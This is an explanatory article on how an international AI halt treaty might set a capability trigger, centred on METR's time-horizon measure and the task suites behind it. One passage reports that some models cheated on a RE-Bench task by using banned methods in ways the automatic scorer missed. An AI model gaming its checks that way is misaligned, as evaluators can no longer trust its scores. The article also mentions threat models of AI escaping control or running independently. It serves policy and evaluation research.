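# Which tasks should an AI halt treaty measure? Task suites and time-horizon triggers

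## Halt agreements, capability triggers and task horizons

In an AI halt agreement, states agree to stop training AI systems beyond a certain size or level of ability. The agreement concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Proponents fear that a future system could escape human control or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and they doubt that any one country will hold back while its rivals continue.

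Some proposals would start the halt on the day the agreement enters into force. Under a conditional halt, the parties can continue training until AI systems meet an agreed condition, called the trigger, and must then stop. A capability trigger is a condition about what AI systems can do, such as carrying out AI research without human help. If the parties express that ability as a number, the cutoff is the value at which they must stop.

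AI companies already have conditional halt policies, which Painter (2025) describes in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. Painter directs policy at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents (AI systems that act on a computer over many steps) for dangerous abilities. Under these policies, a company lists in advance the abilities it would not yet know how to handle safely. If a model shows one of them before the safeguards are ready, the company halts further development until they are. Painter likes this approach because people can agree to it even if they disagree about how fast AI is advancing. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept the commitment because they expect that the condition will not be met and the company will not have to halt. The same reasoning could apply to states that disagree about how near the danger is. But a conditional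 commitment is only as good as the test that triggers it, and Painter reports that companies often ask METR which tests to use for each threshold.

Most published proposals for international agreements limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is easier to count than ability. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), usually written as powers of ten because the figures are so large. A developer can estimate it before a training run begins, and an inspector can check it by monitoring the chips, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until the model exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a halt, grants in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that thresholds on capabilities would be ideal. It chose compute because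 a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone has measured it.

A compute limit can stop a training run before it starts, whereas a capability trigger stops the next run based on a test of the last model. Whoever sets a capability trigger has to place it below the level they fear and guess how far beyond it one more round of training could take a model.

### What the published proposals use

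MIRI's own proposal is a full treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to be reported in advance to a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, with the training code and an estimate of the compute. If the agency did not answer within 30 days, the run could go ahead unless the agency asked for more time. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

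These limits are deliberately low. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars, and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model somewhat behind the frontier when MIRI wrote, used about four times as much compute. Models trained before the agreement would stay in use, but the draft would halt frontier training whether or not any model had shown signs of danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the academic version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which a coalition led by the United States and China enforces the limits by tracking AI chips. They think the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but say the political will does not exist.

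One clause of the MIRI draft covers capabilities. The agency may monitor the runs it has approved, request copies of the model along the way, and order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The clause specifies no test or score, so the agency's staff would have to decide what counts as worrisome. The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which gives them little help because an inspector cannot safely test for that ability. This discretion is hard to game, because developers cannot train a model to stay just under a threshold that hasn't been specified. However, it also leaves a government unable to tell in advance when it will have to stop.

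The draft does have a procedure for updating its numbers, which a treaty with a cutoff in hours would also need. The agency's director-general may change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless a 15-member council approves it.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, come closer to a conditional halt. They reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and then proposed their own "conditional AI safety treaty". Compute is only a first filter in this treaty. Developers of models above the compute threshold would have to submit to audits by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The auditors would examine a model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, and would have to be convinced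 that it poses no unacceptable risk. If they decide that it does, the states must ensure that development pauses. The auditors' judgment of risk therefore triggers the pause, and test results are only part of the evidence for it, alongside written safety arguments from the developer.

The paper leaves the compute threshold to the safety institutes. The proposals it reviews set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, even though the unit is more or less settled. Of the proposals in its discussion of thresholds, only the one from the campaign group PauseAI included capabilities in the threshold itself. PauseAI's threshold covered models that the group expects to exceed the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, though the group conceded that such a line may be hard to enforce.

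Capability triggers depend on audits, but Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build tests of AI systems that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Rewording a prompt can change the result considerably. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would persuade a government to intervene, then designing a test to produce it. For a treaty, this means choosing tasks for what success on them would prove, even where other tasks are cheaper to run.

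*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) ties the timing of a slowdown to a capability milestone. It is mainly about American regulation, though Lifland and colleagues regard their recommendations as broadly similar for an international deal. They are confident that governments should slow AI development sharply at around the "Automated Coder", the point at which AI companies would sooner dismiss all their human software engineers than give up using AI. Their median estimates for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. They suggest that the government measure capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many standard tests, to check whether limits on how companies use their compute are working and to adjust those limits. They also warn that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a milestone, it may have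 passed more dangerous ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a later piece on proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Lifland (2026) prefers caps on research compute to capability thresholds.

Conditions can also be used to relax a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) deals with how a halt might end, and assumes a cap on training compute that rises once the parties meet some condition. A measure of AI ability that states trusted could be useful there too.

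### What a task horizon is

None of these proposals measures ability in a unit that diplomats would recognise, as they did tonnage for warships. The task horizon is a candidate for such a measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced it in March 2025 and explains it on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

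One of METR's longer tasks, building a program that plays an unfamiliar board game at expert level, takes a skilled person about a day. METR measures the length of most tasks by paying professionals to attempt them and recording their times; for some, it relies on experts' estimates. It then runs an AI agent on all the tasks, which range from a few seconds to many hours, and scores each attempt. Agents tend to do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, which is called its time horizon. An agent with a one-day horizon has an estimated 50% chance of success on day-long tasks such as the board-game program.

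The time horizon measures how hard a task an AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. It is often mistaken for the length of time an AI can work unattended, but agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An agent that runs for a week on a long list of small, independent jobs has therefore not shown a horizon of a week.

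A time horizon describes only the tasks it was measured on, so a two-hour horizon does not mean, as is often supposed, that an AI can do whatever a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Even on these tasks, the horizon gives only a probability of success. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours; someone who already knew the project would often need less. Some work is also worth handing over only to a system that succeeds at least 98% of the time,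 and it is hard to tell from a 50% horizon whether a system meets that standard.

### From a horizon to a cutoff

A treaty could in principle use this measure directly by requiring the parties to halt frontier training once any AI agent's time horizon reaches a set number of hours. No known draft treaty, bill or published proposal states its trigger this way.

METR has come closest to judging danger by time horizon, though it did so in a risk assessment and did not propose a trigger. In November 2025 it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, to assess the risk of AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and of AI that can acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. METR measured a horizon of about two hours and 40 minutes and, on pessimistic assumptions, projected that the trend would reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought that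 most such projections would stay under 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger.

The projection may partly answer MIRI's objection that capabilities become known too late. If horizons grow at a steady rate, the parties can act on a forecast instead of waiting for a model to cross the threshold. METR warned, however, that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in compute could break the trend, and a treaty would matter most in those cases.

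METR's 20-hour figure also applies specifically to software work. Its examples of longer tasks include rebuilding an old Flash video game by playing it, and setting up a language-model service that keeps running when hardware fails. Part of METR's reassurance came from evidence outside the test. It had seen agents solve hour-long coding problems in its suite but make catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine, so it treated the software horizon as a generous upper estimate of what agents could do in the world. A government that applied the 20-hour figure to office work could not rely on that reasoning.

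A time horizon also needs to be reported with its success rate and confidence interval. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 30 minutes, so it would have met a one-hour cutoff at the lower success rate but fallen well short at 80%. Measurement error can make an even larger difference. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Under a ten-hour cutoff, governments that wanted to stop and governments that wanted to continue could both have cited that result.

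Negotiators could settle such matters by choosing a success rate and a rule for doubtful cases. The choice of tasks changes the measured horizon much more. Using the same method, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve viewing and operating a screen than on software tasks. At that ratio, a model with a 40-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour on screen tasks. A treaty with a 40-hour cutoff would halt that model's training if the cutoff applied to software tasks but not if it applied to screen tasks, so drafters have not agreed on when to stop until they specify the tasks.

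## How the choice of tasks sets the measured horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the full calculation behind METR's horizons. The suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. If several people completed a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded result, such as how fast a program runs, the researchers chose a human level of performance as the pass mark.

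The curve that METR fits to each agent's results has success on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty. It is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β is the slope. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, or about 1.8 on METR's tasks, where β averages about 0.6.

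Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and faces a task that takes a person 240 minutes. The task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the exponent is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The odds of failure are then e^1.2, or 3.3 to 1, and p is about 23%. On the same curve, the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

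A computer finds the h and β that make the agent's whole record of successes and failures most likely. The horizon therefore depends on every task in the suite, including tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon.

### The mix of tasks and the range of lengths

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. If a suite happens to include the easier ones, every model's measured horizon rises. In a review of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of any statistical choice. The suite it reviewed, TH1.1, has about 230 tasks covering lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kind of task that is common at a given length strongly influences the results at that length. METR estimates that the effect is often a factor of two in either direction.

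Some tasks are near-copies of one another, such as building crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR groups these into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

Leaving out particular tasks can change the measured horizon far more. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, and METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks in case developers had trained on them. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage on the public tasks came from a handful of machine-learning research problems, on which it succeeded in 86 to 100% of attempts, compared with 0 to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic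 told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Both versions of the suite are defensible, but under a ten-hour cutoff only the full suite would have triggered a halt.

Few tasks are close in length to an agent's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 in the range of lengths that then mattered most for leading models, and pointed out that one or two extra successes would lengthen a horizon significantly.

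The range of task lengths also affects the measured horizon. No task in TH1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours. When a model can do most of the long tasks, few failures remain to show where its curve falls, and its results on very short tasks start to affect the estimate. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on those short tasks, so if the model fails a few, the best-fitting curve is flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this by altering Opus 4.6's record so that it had succeeded on every task below 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

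A model can therefore cross a cutoff partly because it makes careless mistakes on easy tasks. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, and the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. It had also just fixed an error in its fitting procedure that had inflated recent horizons by a smaller amount. All of these changes fall within the published confidence intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

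Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but people would have to do them to establish how long they take. If a treaty had a cutoff of 100 hours, two human attempts at each of fifty 100-hour tasks would take 10,000 hours of skilled work, or about five years of full-time work for one person, before any AI was tested.

### Whose time counts

METR's human baselines (timed attempts by people) come mostly from outside contractors with about five years' experience. To check how much faster someone who already knew the project would be, Kwa and colleagues timed both contractors and the staff who maintain the code on five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One simple bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. A harder issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes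 before the maintainers would accept it.

The researchers also ran three AI models on these issues. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. METR's horizons therefore seem to reflect how long tasks take a capable outsider. If the ratio between contractor and maintainer times held generally, a ten-hour horizon in contractor time would correspond to between 33 minutes and two hours of a maintainer's time. Five issues from one repository are too few to establish the ratio, but a treaty would need to specify whose hours it uses. The choice is awkward for anyone worried about AI that automates AI research, because the people it would replace know their own code very well.

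How long people take on a task depends on their skill as well as their familiarity with it. METR noted in January 2026 that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. Some of the recorded time also has little to do with the work. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

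A different reference group can change the apparent rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' familiarity would need. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on these bugs, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. The likely reason is that, by the standard of METR's contractors, the annotators underestimated the time needed for the easiest bugs more than for the hard ones. This made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth from there look too fast.

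### Failed attempts and estimated times

People often fail at these tasks too. On the longer tasks in the original study, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR used only the successful ones to set the task lengths. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because measuring how a person's chance of success grows with time would take a great many attempts, and because many of the failures had causes that do not apply to an AI. Some contractors lacked the right expertise or seemed to get bored. The payment scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

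Counting only successes still makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest have dropped out. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues paid contractors to spend up to eight hours on a task, but when they calculated the contractors' horizon by the same method as for the AI agents, it came to about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low for the reasons above.

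How to average people's completion times is a smaller choice. If one person takes an hour on a task and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. METR estimates that using the ordinary mean would increase its measured task lengths by about 25% on average.

When no one has successfully completed a task, an expert estimates its length. Experts estimated the lengths of 21 tasks in the original suite and 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1. METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Single human attempts are not much more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of three. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are likely to have overestimated lengths, which raises the measured horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction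 would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. This change is about as large as METR's correction for noise but in the opposite direction, so it is hard to tell whether the published horizons are too high or too low. In the same analysis, horizons rose or fell by a factor of 2.3 when the recorded times were assumed to be systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

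The doubling time was more stable, moving by less than 10% in every version. If every task really took twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler identified a possible error of this kind, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test for it with the public data.

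That robustness to timing errors does not extend to every change of definition. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to define the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the human baseliners. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

A stable doubling time is more reassuring for forecasters than for treaty drafters, because a treaty would trigger a halt at a specific time horizon. If horizons double every four months, changing the measured horizon by a factor of 2.3 would move the halt earlier or later by nearly five months.

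### Whether an hour means the same thing everywhere on the scale

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to show how that difficulty changes with human time. The difficulty of a typical task rises fairly steadily over most of the range but barely changes between two and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

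Nguyen and Fithian do not offer a cause. Part of the cause may be the time people spend reading instructions on short tasks, which makes those tasks longer but no harder for an AI.

Their models predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's kind of curve did, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the finding barely changes recent horizons. It matters more for tasks longer than those measured so far, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue. If a treaty's cutoff fell on another flat stretch, a modest improvement could take an AI model from well below the cutoff to well above it in one release. On a steep stretch, the horizon might barely rise even if the model became much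 more capable.

They also calculated a plain ability score for each AI, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's number may thus be a good measure of general ability on this suite even where it is a poor measure of hours. Drafters could therefore freeze a suite together with its recorded times and treat the cutoff as a score on it. Errors in human timing would then matter much less, but the cutoff would no longer mean that an AI can do so many hours of human work, and that meaning is the main attraction of the measure.

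Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, which causes a separate problem at high success rates. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model that allows for this variation. An agent might succeed nearly every time on a typical one-hour task but have almost no chance on a few unusual ones, which lower its average. The 80% horizon for the typical task and the 80% horizon for the average differ by about a factor of ten. A treaty that specified 80% success as a precaution would have to state which of the two horizons applies. Moss also found that four models of how horizons grow over time fit the existing data equally well but give very different forecasts, which weakens the case for triggering a halt on a forecast.

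### What the curve cannot reveal about long tasks

The curve may not describe how an agent fails as it works, though it can be read that way. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might run a constant risk of a fatal error, called a hazard, for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The measured curves fall more slowly than that (the worked case above gave 23% at four hours), and Ord later concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

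Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve cannot show that the hazard declines within each task. If every task has a constant hazard, but the hazard is higher for some tasks than for others, the agent soon fails at the high-hazard tasks, and its successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the low-hazard ones. Success then falls more slowly with length, just as it would if the hazard declined within each task. Zhao shows that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it usually is in METR's data, then falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce exactly the same curve, so more tasks or better timing would not distinguish between them.

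Running an agent several times on the same task helps show whether its success varies from run to run or depends on the task. An agent with 50% success on one-hour tasks might have an even chance on each of them, or it might always succeed on half and always fail on the rest. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The agents METR tested are closer to the second case, as GPT-5's record on tasks of around two hours suggested. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of AI-task pairs. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates given by METR's curve, this would have happened in about 60% of pairs.

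Even repeated runs show how errors build up within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps done alone. Zhao tested this on two openly available reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a program could check each step. In four experiments, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the models had to read in the bigger task. Because the task was artificial, the size of the effect may not carry over to METR's suite, but the experiments show that a long task can be harder from its first step.

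Why agents fail at long projects affects what a cutoff would protect against. If small errors accumulate, a developer could get agents to complete longer projects by splitting the work into short pieces and checking each one. Splitting the work would help much less if agents fail because they can't do certain kinds of step. Two agents with the same ten-hour horizon could fail for different reasons, and a treaty body would need results from intermediate checkpoints to tell them apart.

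### When a set of tasks has no usable horizon

A time horizon means little unless longer tasks are harder for AI. In some domains they are barely harder, but the calculation still produces a number of hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study of nine existing benchmarks, excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models tested on it have a slope (β) below 0.25. The slope measures how quickly the odds of failure rise with task length. At 0.25, doubling the length of a task multiplies those odds by only 1.28.

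The difference is easiest to see in two agents that both have a one-hour horizon:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success, β = 0.6 | Chance of success, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 62% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 27% |

With the flatter slope, the horizon is a poor predictor of which tasks the agent can do, and it is also unstable. If the agent's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 60%, its horizon grows by a factor of 1.6 at the steeper slope and triples at the flatter one. A small improvement, or chance variation in the test results, could therefore put a model over a treaty's cutoff.

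The length of a video is a poor measure of how hard it is to answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results, METR estimated that its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. This does not show that the model could do 16 hours of human work, because a person can skip to the relevant scene, and a question about a long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. METR also tried counting only the parts of each video that a viewer needs to answer the question. It tested a small OpenAI model on 3,000 such questions and found little or no relationship between the length of those parts and success. Human working time might predict difficulty better than either measure, but METR could not find any data on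 it.

The other failure is more troubling because the tasks are ordinary software work. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid for them. The success of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant correlation with price, which ought to be a fair guide to an engineer's hours. METR advised against calculating a horizon from the prices and suggested reporting the share of the money that a model earns instead. Six months later, METR still had no explanation for the lack of correlation. Price may be a poor substitute for time, but a treaty body trying to save money on human baselines would be tempted to use such substitutes.

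Some published horizons have not been checked with the slope test, because a benchmark's overall score is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. When that score is all a benchmark reports, METR assumes a slope of 0.6, the value it found on its own tasks, and calculates the horizon from that. METR could check this method on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true slope there was much steeper than 0.6, and assuming 0.6 made progress look faster than it was. METR reports particularly high uncertainty for OSWorld, a test of computer use, and lists task-by-task results for it among the data it would still like to have.

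A benchmark can also pass the slope test with one model and fail it with a later one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the time humans took on a question appeared to predict its difficulty well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. As models approach the top score, they do almost as well on questions that take humans a long time as on those that take less, and METR can no longer measure their horizons robustly. A treaty body would therefore have to repeat the slope test with each new generation of models and have a harder suite ready before the old one stopped working.

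## Software and AI-research tasks: HCAST, RE-Bench and their successors

METR has published three time-horizon suites: TH1 in March 2025, TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November 2026. All three consist mostly of software and AI-research tasks. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart of horizons over time helped prompt calls for an AI slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. A treaty drafter looking for an existing test would probably start with these suites, so it matters how consistent their results have been.

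### What the tasks are

TH1 combined 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 of them, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. The person or AI agent gets written instructions, usually no longer than a few paragraphs, and any code, data or documents the task requires. A program scores the result.

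One of the shortest tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. Kwa and colleagues also describe a nine-minute task to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. An agent can do all of these by typing commands and editing text, without a mouse.

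RE-Bench has only seven tasks, all open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering. Each has a score to raise as far as possible, with no set finishing point. One task is to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. Another is to restore as much performance as possible to a small language model whose internal table of words has been scrambled. A third is to predict the best size and training length for a model, using only experiments with less than a fiftieth of its compute. AI companies make similar predictions, on a larger scale, before large training runs.

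METR has 71 eight-hour attempts at the RE-Bench tasks by 61 human experts. Because the experts had a time limit rather than a target score, METR gives every task a length of eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it. A typical expert would therefore reach the pass mark only about half the time. The experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark. If METR repeated the attempts with today's tools, the pass mark would probably be higher, and an AI that passed in 2025 might fail.

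The third collection, SWAA, has 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. Each is a single step that programmers often perform, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, deciding which team should handle an alert, or filling in one missing word of code. METR wrote them to measure the early part of the trend, because its other tasks were too hard for any model released before 2023. GPT-3, for example, scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench.

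The short SWAA tasks were timed differently from the HCAST tasks. METR's own staff did the SWAA human baselines, with a timer that started after they had read the general instructions, whereas HCAST times include reading the instructions and finding out how to submit an answer. There are also no tasks between SWAA's longest, at 30 seconds, and HCAST's shortest, at about a minute. METR's original time-horizon estimate for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was 36 seconds, which falls in that gap, so it came from a curve fitted to results on shorter and longer tasks.

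### Why METR chose software and research

One of METR's main concerns is that AI could automate AI research. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of it once time horizons reached tens of hours. Software and research engineering tasks are samples of that work, so progress on them is more direct evidence of how close AI is to automating it than progress on, say, legal tasks would be.

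Software tasks are also practical to grade, because a program can check whether code runs, or how fast, without an expert spending hours on each attempt. People and AI agents can work in the same text-only environment, and in 2025 the agents were much better with text than with images. Kwa and colleagues also wanted tasks that resembled useful work. Designers of other benchmarks had often picked questions because current models failed them, which makes AI look worse relative to people than it is.

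On METR's tasks, human time is a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI, which matters for a treaty. In the first study, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship remained strong across TH1.1 as a whole, although it was flat between two and 30 minutes. Of the fields researchers have measured, software may be the one where a cutoff in hours makes the most sense as a measurement, whether or not software skill is the ability governments should fear.

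### The first suite and the seven-month doubling

In TH1, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for the best model in March 2025. OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April, reached 110 minutes. The doubling time over the whole period was 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

The steady line conceals very uneven progress on the three collections, as these average success rates from Kwa and colleagues show:

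| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | no figure | 65% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 already scored close to the maximum on SWAA. For the next two years, most of the measurable progress showed up on HCAST, while RE-Bench scores stayed close to zero. Then o3, released less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored ten times as high as that model on RE-Bench but only seven points higher on HCAST. If a treaty had used RE-Bench alone, its inspectors would have seen no progress from GPT-4, very little from its successors, and then a large jump with o3.

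Mastering one more of the seven tasks adds 14 points, though, so the size of that leap is uncertain. Some models also cheated on the RE-Bench task that bans certain programming methods, by using those methods indirectly in ways the automatic scorer could not detect. Kwa and colleagues judged that this did not meaningfully affect their results.

They also read a sample of failed attempts to find out what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that did not work. OpenAI's later reasoning model, o1, did this in only two of 32 failures. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task or submitting an answer too early. The two samples are not quite alike, because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Much of the growth in time horizons up to then seems to have come from agents noticing a mistake and trying something else.

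The scoring rule changed the result considerably, even with the same tasks. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of a pass or a fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was nearly two hours, about as long as o3's under pass/fail scoring. They think partial credit makes recent models look better than they are, because averaging half marks on a long task is easier than matching a human on half of the attempts.

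The seven-month figure also averaged over a period when progress was probably speeding up. Excluding SWAA and models from before 2023 gave a doubling time of 172 days. The difference was within the margin of error, but later models kept exceeding the long-run trend. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt considered this only somewhat faster than before. He thought very fast progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, while GPT-5 had just scored a little over two hours.

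### TH1.1 and a revised past

By late 2025 the best models were succeeding at many of the longest tasks in TH1, most of which took people eight hours or less. METR responded in January 2026 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks in 79 families. It added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, but kept the same method.

For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell by about a fifth, from 165 days on TH1 to 131 days on TH1.1, partly because some older models did worse on the new tasks. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four, and that of Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, fell from about six minutes to four. If the early points move down and the later ones do not, the trend line becomes steeper.

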